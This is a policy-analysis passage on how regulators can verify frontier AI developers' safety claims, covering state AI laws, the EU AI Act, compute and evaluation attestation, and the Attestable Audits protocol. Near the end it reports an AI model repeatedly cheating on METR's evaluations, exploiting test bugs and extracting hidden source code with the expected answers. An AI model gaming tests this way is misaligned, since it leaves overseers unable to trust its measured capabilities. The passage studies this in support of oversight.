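The strongest experiment on checking comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, and shows that an outside auditor can be nearly as unreliable as the company's own word. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

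Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator:

1. assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
2. paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund; and
3. sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called *back-checking*.

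In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because a high reading would now reach the regulator.

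The deterrence model explains why the reform worked. Previously, auditors could gain future business by misreporting readings, with little chance of being caught. Random assignment and central payment removed most of that gain, and back-checks raised the chance of detection. The reform's effect didn't depend on auditors becoming more conscientious or on the wording above their signatures.

Because the researchers chose the plants for the new system at random, differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts. Randomly assigning auditors to plants might have achieved most of the improvement alone, or very little without back-checks. This matters to a regulator with a limited budget, since assigning auditors costs much less than repeating their work. Duflo and colleagues also tested auditors, not the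 plants' own statements, so the study doesn't show how honest a plant manager would be if a regulator occasionally checked a self-certification.

The method also relies on a measurement that someone else can repeat. An independent team could return to the same chimney and take another reading. To back-check the results in Annex 1, a team would need the same version of Model M, the tools and instructions the developer used, and enough computing power to rerun the tests. A regulator that wanted to assign evaluators at random would also need a pool of qualified people who didn't depend on the developer for their next job.

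## What frontier AI developers must state and sign

California and New York have passed laws that make large AI developers publish safety plans, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents. Neither law itself requires an officer to sign these documents, swear to them or declare them true under penalty of perjury. Both ban materially false or misleading statements and let the state's attorney general seek a civil penalty from the company. An earlier Californian bill would have required a senior officer's signature, and one draft would have made it perjury to lie in the signed document.

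### SB 1047's certifications under penalty of perjury

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and others likely to perform about as well. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to decide before training a covered model whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone create a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it had to certify that conclusion under penalty of perjury and give its reasons to a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division.

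A developer that couldn't rule out such a capability had to certify every year that it was following the bill's safety rules. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign. A California Legislature summary of an early draft describes this annual certification without any perjury wording. But by 16 April the bill's text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required that wording on three filings:

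- before training, the developer's reasons for excluding a hazardous capability;
- after training, the same conclusion if the developer reached it by testing, with the methods and results; and
- every year, for all other covered models, the officer's certification of compliance, with the outcome of the tests and an assessment of the risk that the developer's safety protocol might fail to prevent harm.

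The test results resemble claim (b) of the invented filing. The conclusion that a developer can "reasonably exclude" a danger is closer to claim (c), so perjury would have been much harder to prove for that conclusion than for the test results.

Under the April text, a developer that wrongly ruled out a hazardous capability in good faith would still have counted as complying with that part of the bill if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other safety rules.

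### Why Wiener removed the perjury clause

The perjury clause became one of the most disputed parts of the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model's performance and harms a model causes are not perjury.

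Wiener was right that honest mistakes are not perjury under California or federal law. But an innocent officer might still fear an investigation, and some critics warned that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause. If a model contributed to a disaster, investigators would read years of internal messages, and at a company with many researchers they would probably find some that expressed doubts about the model's safety. Even an officer who eventually won might spend years defending the case.

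Supporters could reply that the bill dealt with mass casualties, and that deliberately lying about precautions against them deserved a criminal penalty. Brookings thought that removing the clause might make little difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely. But the rarity of convictions is weak evidence that the clause wouldn't affect behavior. If Bill Owens told the truth about HealthSouth, Weston Smith nearly refused to sign because of the threat of prison, even though no one had yet been convicted under the new law.

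Wiener dropped the clause in August 2024. Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill. Certifications of compliance became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the Attorney General because the amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. He wrote that the bill created no new criminal liability and that the statements would fall under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency.

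Neither Calvin nor Brookings names that law, and they describe it differently. Brookings calls it California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Section 115 of the California Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office, might also have applied. An officer accused of lying in a statement of compliance could have argued that the statement was not the kind of document the section covers. If that argument failed, the officer would have faced a felony charge even without the perjury clause, so the amendment may have affected which crime could be charged more than it affected the risk of prison.

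### The unsworn statement of compliance

The version of *SB 1047* that the California Legislature passed still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a statement every year. It also required a first statement within 30 days of putting a model into commercial or public use. The bill contained no perjury wording or printed warning, so this was a bare signed statement.

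The contents had improved, however. The officer had to describe how he or she had checked the company's compliance, including which materials the officer had read, what testing supported the statement and how to contact any outsiders the company had relied on. The April draft had required nothing so specific about the officer's own inquiry. A lie about which reports the officer had read would be easier to disprove than a lie about whether a danger could be reasonably excluded.

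The passed bill also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. The lead auditor would have signed the audit report, and the Attorney General could have asked to see it unredacted. Each developer would still have chosen and paid its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The bill's safeguards against this conflict of interest were state rules for auditors and civil penalties for those who deliberately or recklessly broke them.

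The penalties for developers were less convincing. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $10 million. But after the August amendments, these penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If an officer lied about compliance without causing either, the state could have sought an injunction but not a fine under this provision. The bill separately prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the developer's safety protocol, but only where they already broke another state law.

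Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. It no longer contained the perjury clause, so we can't infer from the veto whether he would have accepted one.

### SB 53 bans false statements without requiring a signature

California's next attempt became law. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on *large frontier developers*, those whose revenue, counted together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must:

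- publish a *frontier AI framework*, a plan that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally; and
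- report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it.

None of these documents needs an officer's signature, so they fall below even the least formal of the four degrees. The law instead bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their framework. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which now contains the ban, exempts any statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

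This ban is broader than perjury law because it covers misleading statements as well as false ones. It also applies equally to reports to the state, interviews and blog posts.

A developer must meet both conditions of the exception. Suppose the officer states, and sincerely believes, that Model M failed every biological weapons test, but never asked the evaluation team for its results. If the model passed one, the officer hasn't committed perjury, because he or she believed the statement. The company may still have broken SB 53, because it was unreasonable to make the statement without asking. In effect, the exception requires something close to "reasonable inquiry" even if the form doesn't contain those words. The text doesn't settle whether the state or the developer has to prove good faith.

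According to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature amended the bill to add the good-faith exception to the ban and to cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty applies to each violation and depends on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

The law forbids every frontier developer to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section mentions only large developers. A start-up that trained a model with 10^26 operations on investors' money, and earned less than $500 million, could break the ban without facing this penalty. It might still be liable under other laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

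### How the ban would treat the invented filing

SB 53 doesn't require a statement like claim (a), that Model M's training compute was below 10^26 operations. A developer below the threshold has nothing to file, and one above it doesn't have to report its total. Each company determines for itself whether the law applies, counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other material changes. A false compute figure may not count as a statement "about catastrophic risk". If the true figure were above the threshold, a large developer's failure to publish the required reports would be a clearer violation than the false figure.

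The legislature seems to have noticed the difficulty. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to prefer ones that people other than the developer can verify. These reviews may lead to a better test, but they don't give the state a way to check compute in the meantime.

The ban covers claim (b) much more clearly, because the transparency report has to summarise the results of the developer's risk assessments. An invented result would be false, and a selective list of results could be misleading. Claim (c), that the remaining risk is acceptable, is also a statement about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could argue that the claim misled readers about its basis, much as Justice Kagan described in *Omnicare*. A developer with a careful safety case and a record of its internal disagreements would have a good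 answer to that argument.

The discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, raises an objection to any such ban. If a company risks a penalty for saying something misleading about catastrophic risk, its safest course may be to avoid the subject. The worry is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which the law doesn't require. It is weaker for the framework and the transparency report, because a large developer that leaves out required content also breaks the law. Still, lawyers could reduce a required summary to a few guarded sentences, and the state would learn less from those than from a frank account that contained a mistake.

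A company's own staff are the most likely to spot a false statement. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can now report a large developer they believe has misled people about its framework or failed to follow it. Their reports could matter more than the size of the penalty, at least while the state has no routine way to compare a transparency report with the test records behind it. Kevin Berich was able to sue and keep a share of the money in the MORSECORP case, but SB 53 gives private individuals no such right over its penalties.

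### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this version is closer to California's law. The Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and requires similar frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries, but developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days.

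The ban on false statements in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is also the same as California's, including the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law firm Jones Walker says a developer is at fault only if it "knowingly" includes a falsehood, or a materially misleading claim or omission, in its filings, but the final text doesn't contain that limit. A company whose officer carelessly makes a false statement could therefore violate the final text, though it wouldn't violate a ban on knowing falsehoods.

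New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties cover banned statements, missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own framework. Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The unit may raise the chance of detection, which seems necessary under the deterrence model. If one lie in ten is detected, a $3 million penalty costs a repeat offender $300,000 on average, far below the $5 million that a month's delay cost the developer in the earlier example.

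Unlike California, New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current *disclosure statement*. The developer files it with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

The disclosure statement is closer to a business registration than a safety certification. The developer gives its names and addresses, its major owners and three people for officials to contact. It doesn't have to report its training compute or vouch for its safety tests, although DIGIT can ask for more information. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information materially changes.

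A developer that submits false information in this statement faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it, after notice and a hearing. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about a minute. But unlike the larger penalties, this one has the advantage of growing until the company corrects the statement. MORSECORP waited 11 months to correct its cybersecurity score, and under a similar rule it would have owed only about $330,000.

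The good-faith exception to the general ban on false statements doesn't cover this daily penalty, so a developer that misidentifies an owner by mistake could have to pay if it doesn't correct the entry. That seems fair for simple facts the developer can look up, but it would be harsher if DIGIT added questions that call for judgement.

The Act's rules on corrections are looser for incident reports. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to. A 72-hour deadline makes early errors likely, so a duty to correct them would have been useful. The developer could still break the general ban if it kept repeating an account it knew was wrong.

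### Whether New York's portal triggers Penal Law § 210.45

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened an online portal for these filings on 10 November 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a developer must set up access, confirm that it has authorised the person filing, and submit the required information.

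A company lawyer who ticks a box to say "I may act for this developer" confirms his or her own authority but doesn't confirm that the list of owners is accurate. The Act doesn't say how senior this person must be. The three contacts the developer names are responsible for receiving official inquiries, not for the truth of the filing. The EPA's rule for water permits is stricter about who may sign.

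A knowingly false entry would be a state misdemeanour under section 210.45 only if the portal displayed a notice that false statements are punishable under that section, and the law authorised that notice. The RAISE Act doesn't mention such a notice, but it requires developers to file the disclosure statement in the form that DIGIT prescribes. A prosecutor could argue that DIGIT's power to prescribe the form includes adding a notice.

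That argument might succeed, but the charges against Cory Wagner failed because no law authorised the notice. DIGIT can make regulations and could remove the doubt by adopting one that sets out the warning. Even without a valid notice, a person who knowingly filed a false disclosure statement could be charged with New York's separate misdemeanour of offering a false instrument for filing. Either charge would be against the individual who filed, whereas the RAISE Act's own penalties apply mainly to the company.

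DIGIT could go further than a warning. The Act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, which might include a signed certification for the quarterly risk summaries. Following the model of its parent department's annual cybersecurity certification, DIGIT could require the chief executive and the head of safety to sign either a certification of full compliance or an acknowledgment of failure. A developer might challenge the rule by arguing that a signature adds no new information, so DIGIT would do better to also ask the officers what they checked.

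### Audits in Illinois and outside review in New York

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade news site, the law adds independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety obligations. An auditor with access to test records could find the missing tenth evaluation in Annex 1 before an accident revealed it. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who selects and pays these auditors, and whether anyone repeats part of their work.

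California and New York ask large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess risk, and to summarise outside evaluators' involvement in testing each new model. A developer could truthfully answer that the outsiders had a very small role. New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. This should help the state recognise a weak framework. The centre would need access to a developer's systems and records to find out whether the developer followed its framework, but the Act gives it no express right to either.

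### Signed statements under privacy and European law

California requires some technology companies to make declarations under penalty of perjury about privacy, but not about catastrophic risk. Regulations under the state's consumer privacy law require many businesses to assess the risks of activities such as selling personal data or using it to train certain automated decision systems. An executive must then submit summary information to the state's privacy agency and declare under penalty of perjury that it is true and correct. A frontier developer could therefore have to make a more formal statement about how it handles customers' data than about whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The first privacy submissions are due in April 2028.

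The privacy declaration is easier to defend than SB 1047's was. The executive mainly certifies that the business carried out its assessments and described them accurately, and doesn't have to certify that the remaining risk is low. The agency can also demand the full assessments, so a lie about whether they exist would be easy to expose.

The European Union's AI Act also requires a signature, but for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants. Once those rules apply, the provider will have to sign an *EU declaration of conformity*, which states that the system meets the Act's requirements and that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. The declaration gives the signatory's name and position but contains no oath or perjury wording. For many high-risk systems, the provider itself will assess whether the system meets the requirements.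 A company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A general-purpose model such as Model M wouldn't need this declaration unless the developer also sold it as a high-risk system. But the AI Act requires more information about the model's training than the American laws do. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training. This is the closest existing duty to claim (a).

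The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. It can also evaluate the model. The European rules for these models do not require an officer's signature, but they provide a larger penalty and a better way to check the answer. Evidence from tax returns and pollution audits suggests that this is the more useful combination.

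### The filing duties compared

The table compares the main duties. The penalties are maximums, and a company that breaks one of these laws may face others as well.

| Filing | Signer | Wording | Ban on false statements | Penalty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft: annual certification | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Declaration under penalty of perjury | Perjury law | Four years in prison for perjury | Third-party audits "as appropriate" |
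| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed: annual statement | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Bare signed statement | Mostly left to other state laws | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | Annual independent audit |
| SB 53: framework, reports and summaries | Nobody specified | No signature required | False or misleading statements, unless reasonable and in good faith | $1 million per violation, for large developers | None required |
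| RAISE Act: framework, reports and summaries | Nobody specified | No signature required | False or misleading statements, unless reasonable and in good faith | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers | University centre helps review frameworks |
| RAISE Act: disclosure statement | Person authorised to file for the developer | Set by DIGIT | False information, with no express good-faith exception | $1,000 a day until corrected | None required |
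| California privacy rules: risk-assessment submission | Executive responsible for the assessments | Declaration under penalty of perjury | Perjury law | Four years in prison for perjury | Agency can demand the full assessments |
| EU AI Act: high-risk declaration | Named person signing for the provider | Bare signed statement | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for such replies | Outside assessor for some systems |
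| EU AI Act: information on general-purpose models | Nobody specified | No signature required | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to formal requests | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Commission can evaluate the model |

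## Attestation for training runs and evaluations

A regulator that received the invented filing today would have little besides the officer's word for claims (a) and (b). The developer could support both with *technical attestation*, in which hardware or software produces a cryptographically signed record of what a computer ran. A good record could show that a particular program ran on a particular model and produced a particular score. It couldn't show that the developer had listed every training run or picked a suitable test, so an officer would still have to vouch for those. Both claims would also have to be made more precise before anyone could check them.

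### What counts as training compute

Suppose the developer's records show that Model M went through two stages of training.

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| First training run | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Later reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1.07 × 10^26 |

The first run is below the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the total is 7 per cent above it. California's law counts later fine-tuning together with the original run, so claim (a) would be wrong under that law. But if a form asks only for "training compute", an officer can report the first run and argue later that the answer was literally true.

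Even "all training" can be read in more than one way. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. If two-thirds of the operations in the second stage were used to generate attempts and one-third to adjust the model, a developer that counted only the adjustments would report 9.7 × 10^25 operations, which would put Model M back under the threshold.

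Some techniques make a model more capable without adding much to its total training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes several that other researchers have identified. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, enlarge a model first trained below the threshold, or let the released model compute for longer before it answers.

The developer should therefore state in the certificate what it has counted. A better version of claim (a) would be:

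> (a) The developer used 1.07 × 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train Model M: 9.2 × 10^25 in the first training run and 1.5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, including the generation of attempts. These figures exclude abandoned runs and the training of any other model whose outputs the developer used. Annex 3 lists both separately, as well as every cluster that the developer or its contractors used for this work.

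A *cluster* is a group of connected chips that can work on the same job. An officer who signed this version couldn't later rely on a narrower meaning of "training".

### How signed records could support the figure

One way to calculate training compute is to multiply four numbers, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes for audits of cloud customers:

> operations = peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

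*Utilisation* is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. If the first run used 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 89 days, it took about 9.2 × 10^25 operations.

An inspector could count the chips and look up their peak speed. Utilisation is much harder to check from outside because the building would look the same if it changed. At 44 per cent utilisation, the first run alone would have passed 10^26.

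Signed records could supply the missing number, although some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. The process would work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip signs its reports with the key, so the regulator can tell a genuine report from an invented one.
2. When the chip starts up, it calculates a *hash* of the software it loads and signs the result. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The regulator compares the signed hash with that of the approved software.
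3. A meter in the chip counts operations and stores the total in a counter that can only go up.
4. The developer records the data, code, settings, hardware, and start and end times of the run, and sends the regulator a hash of each record as the work proceeds.
5. At regular intervals the developer saves a copy of the half-trained model, called a *checkpoint*, and sends the regulator its hash too.
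6. An inspector picks stretches of training at random, reruns each one from its first checkpoint to its last on a trusted computer, and compares the result with the developer's.
7. The inspector adds up the metered operations and checks that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running.

Hashes let the developer keep its logs confidential until an inspection, while preventing it from rewriting them unnoticed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a training record of this kind should contain, and *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that already issues signed records of training jobs for outsiders to verify. But if the developer logged a false figure in the first place, the hash would still be valid. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that matching hashes show that nobody has altered the stored data, but that an inspector would have to rerun the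 computation to show that the developer did it honestly.

The inspector wouldn't have to rerun much. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, 20 random checks would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch, and 60 would have a 95 per cent chance. The back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors relied on the same principle.

Exact reruns are difficult, however, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. *OVIG* (2026) notes that methods of making training more repeatable can raise its cost or change how it normally works. An inspector may have to accept a close match, which gives a dishonest developer some room to hide small discrepancies.

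The meter is a bigger problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes secure meters and one-way counters among the components of a verifiable chip, but emphasises that these would have to withstand physical tampering by well-resourced owners. Nvidia's H100 chips already count operations, but according to Ansari, Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them.

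Steps 1 and 2 are closer to practical use. They rely on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code ran inside it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this protection slows a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The protection reduced training performance by about 10 to 13 per cent, which would add ten days or so to the 89-day run. It slowed the running of a finished model by only 1 to 3 per cent when they configured the software well.

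Those figures come from researchers at a confidential-computing company, who tested speed, not security, and used a single machine. They expect protected traffic between machines to be harder to handle efficiently, and a run on 30,000 chips depends on such traffic.

### Undeclared clusters and runs

Even if all seven steps worked at the developer's main data centre, the developer could do the reinforcement learning elsewhere. At the same speed and utilisation, 10,000 chips would finish that stage in about 43 days. The signed records from the main data centre would all be genuine and would add up to 9.2 × 10^25.

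*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking declared uses of chips and ruling out undeclared ones as separate tasks. Signed records help inspectors check the declared uses. Inspectors can also use them to find unexplained activity at a known data centre, by comparing the chips' total running time with the declared work. But the records won't help them find a cluster the regulator doesn't know about, because nobody will submit reports on it.

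Outsiders don't know where many AI chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but has identified the buildings that house them for only 15 per cent. The 10,000 chips in the example are about one in every 2,000 worldwide. A government with the power to demand purchase records should do better than a research group that relies mainly on public sources.

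Electricity meters give a regulator a partial check, but only at sites it knows about. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation a determined operator could hide. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), they had more success detecting whether any undeclared training was happening.

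Finding a hidden cluster is mostly a job for conventional investigators. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests auditing organisations suspected of undisclosed purchases. It estimates that illicitly developing a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost roughly $441 million, and spending of that size is hard to keep out of a company's accounts. Staff may also report the cluster. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, but warn that their success depends on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal they are.

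A company could also rent the extra chips. Cloud providers' billing and usage records would show this, but the company could split the work among several providers so that none of them saw the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that providers share information.

### One model, two scores

Claim (b) has a different weakness. A developer can report an evaluation result accurately and still give the regulator the wrong idea of what the model can do.

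GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation used two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected. The provider's harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

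| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known scores also come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and 45 points when both run at high effort. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

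Both scores are legitimate. The lower one is better for comparing models from different companies, and the higher one is closer to what a customer can achieve with OpenAI's own tools. But the opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score, 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people then compared this with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. TNW admits making the same comparison.

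OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that enabling two harness settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

A company advertising a model wants the highest score it can get, but in a safety filing on whether the model could help make a biological weapon, it wants a low one. It could choose a basic harness and truthfully report the equivalent of 62.7 per cent. Criminals will use whatever works best, so a regulator should ask for results from the strongest set-up the developer can reasonably build, as well as a standard one for comparison.

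The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol kept cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

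| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. A developer could reassure a regulator by accurately quoting only METR's 11.3-hour figure. The regulator would then not learn about the uncertainty or the cheating, which is worrying in itself.

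METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. A developer that cites an outside evaluator should state whether it had the power to stop the evaluator from publishing.

### What an evaluation certificate should fix

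The certificate needs enough detail for another team to run the same test and know what the score means.

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, identified by its hash | The developer tests one version and releases another |
| Test set | Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but 7.8% in its headline result |
| Set-up, including harness, tools, instructions and effort | The developer reports Astra's 62.7% without mentioning the 99.9% |
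| Scoring rule | A time horizon of 11.3 hours could also be over 270 |
| Number of attempts | A model that succeeds in 2% of single attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 |
| Discarded runs, with reasons | The developer repeats an erratic test and keeps the most reassuring score |

Claim (b) could then read:

> (b) The developer ran the ten evaluations in Annex 1 on the version of Model M whose hash appears there, and ran no other evaluation of that version's ability to cause catastrophic harm. For each evaluation, Annex 1 gives the test set, set-up, scoring rule and number of attempts, and lists every run the developer discarded and why. The version the developer releases will have the same hash.

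The limit to catastrophic harm matters because developers run many minor tests, and an officer couldn't honestly vouch for a complete list. The last sentence may be too strict. If the developer fixes a small fault after testing, the hash will change, and the developer will have to explain the fix or repeat the evaluations.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

An outside auditor could check much of the new claim (b) by running the tests itself, but neither side may want to hand over what the other needs. The developer wants to keep its model secret, and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment that neither side can look into. The protocol has six main steps:

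1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The protected environment starts up from published software, creates an encryption key and signs a record of what it has loaded. The developer and the auditor both check the record.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the protected environment can open them.
4. The environment runs the test on the model and releases a single overall score.
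5. It signs a record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, test program and questions, and publishes the record in a public log.
6. When somebody later uses the model, also in a protected environment, they receive signed evidence that the answer came from the model that took the test.

The last step addresses the case where a developer tests a cautious version of Model M and releases a different one. The public log could also expose repeated attempts at the evaluation if the environment published every score automatically.

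Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that they compressed to fit. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The table gives the cost per 100,000 *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | General knowledge score |
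|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, on ordinary processors | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Unprotected, with the same number of processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Unprotected, on an AI chip, with the model uncompressed | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Processing tokens in the protected test cost about 48 times as much as processing the same number on an AI chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the AI chip with *unprotected* ordinary processors. Protection roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the difference came from using processors badly suited to the work. At the prototype's speed, 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the AI chip.

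Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected AI chips to cost about five times as much as ordinary testing. Asad and Grunseid later measured an overhead of 1 to 3 per cent, which suggests that the extra cost could be much lower, though they left out the time needed to start the protected environment and check its signatures. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a frontier developer.

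Security may be a problem, because everyone has to trust the company that makes the protected hardware, and researchers have repeatedly broken into earlier versions of it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a regulator can choose which result to trust. But then a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the model or the test questions.

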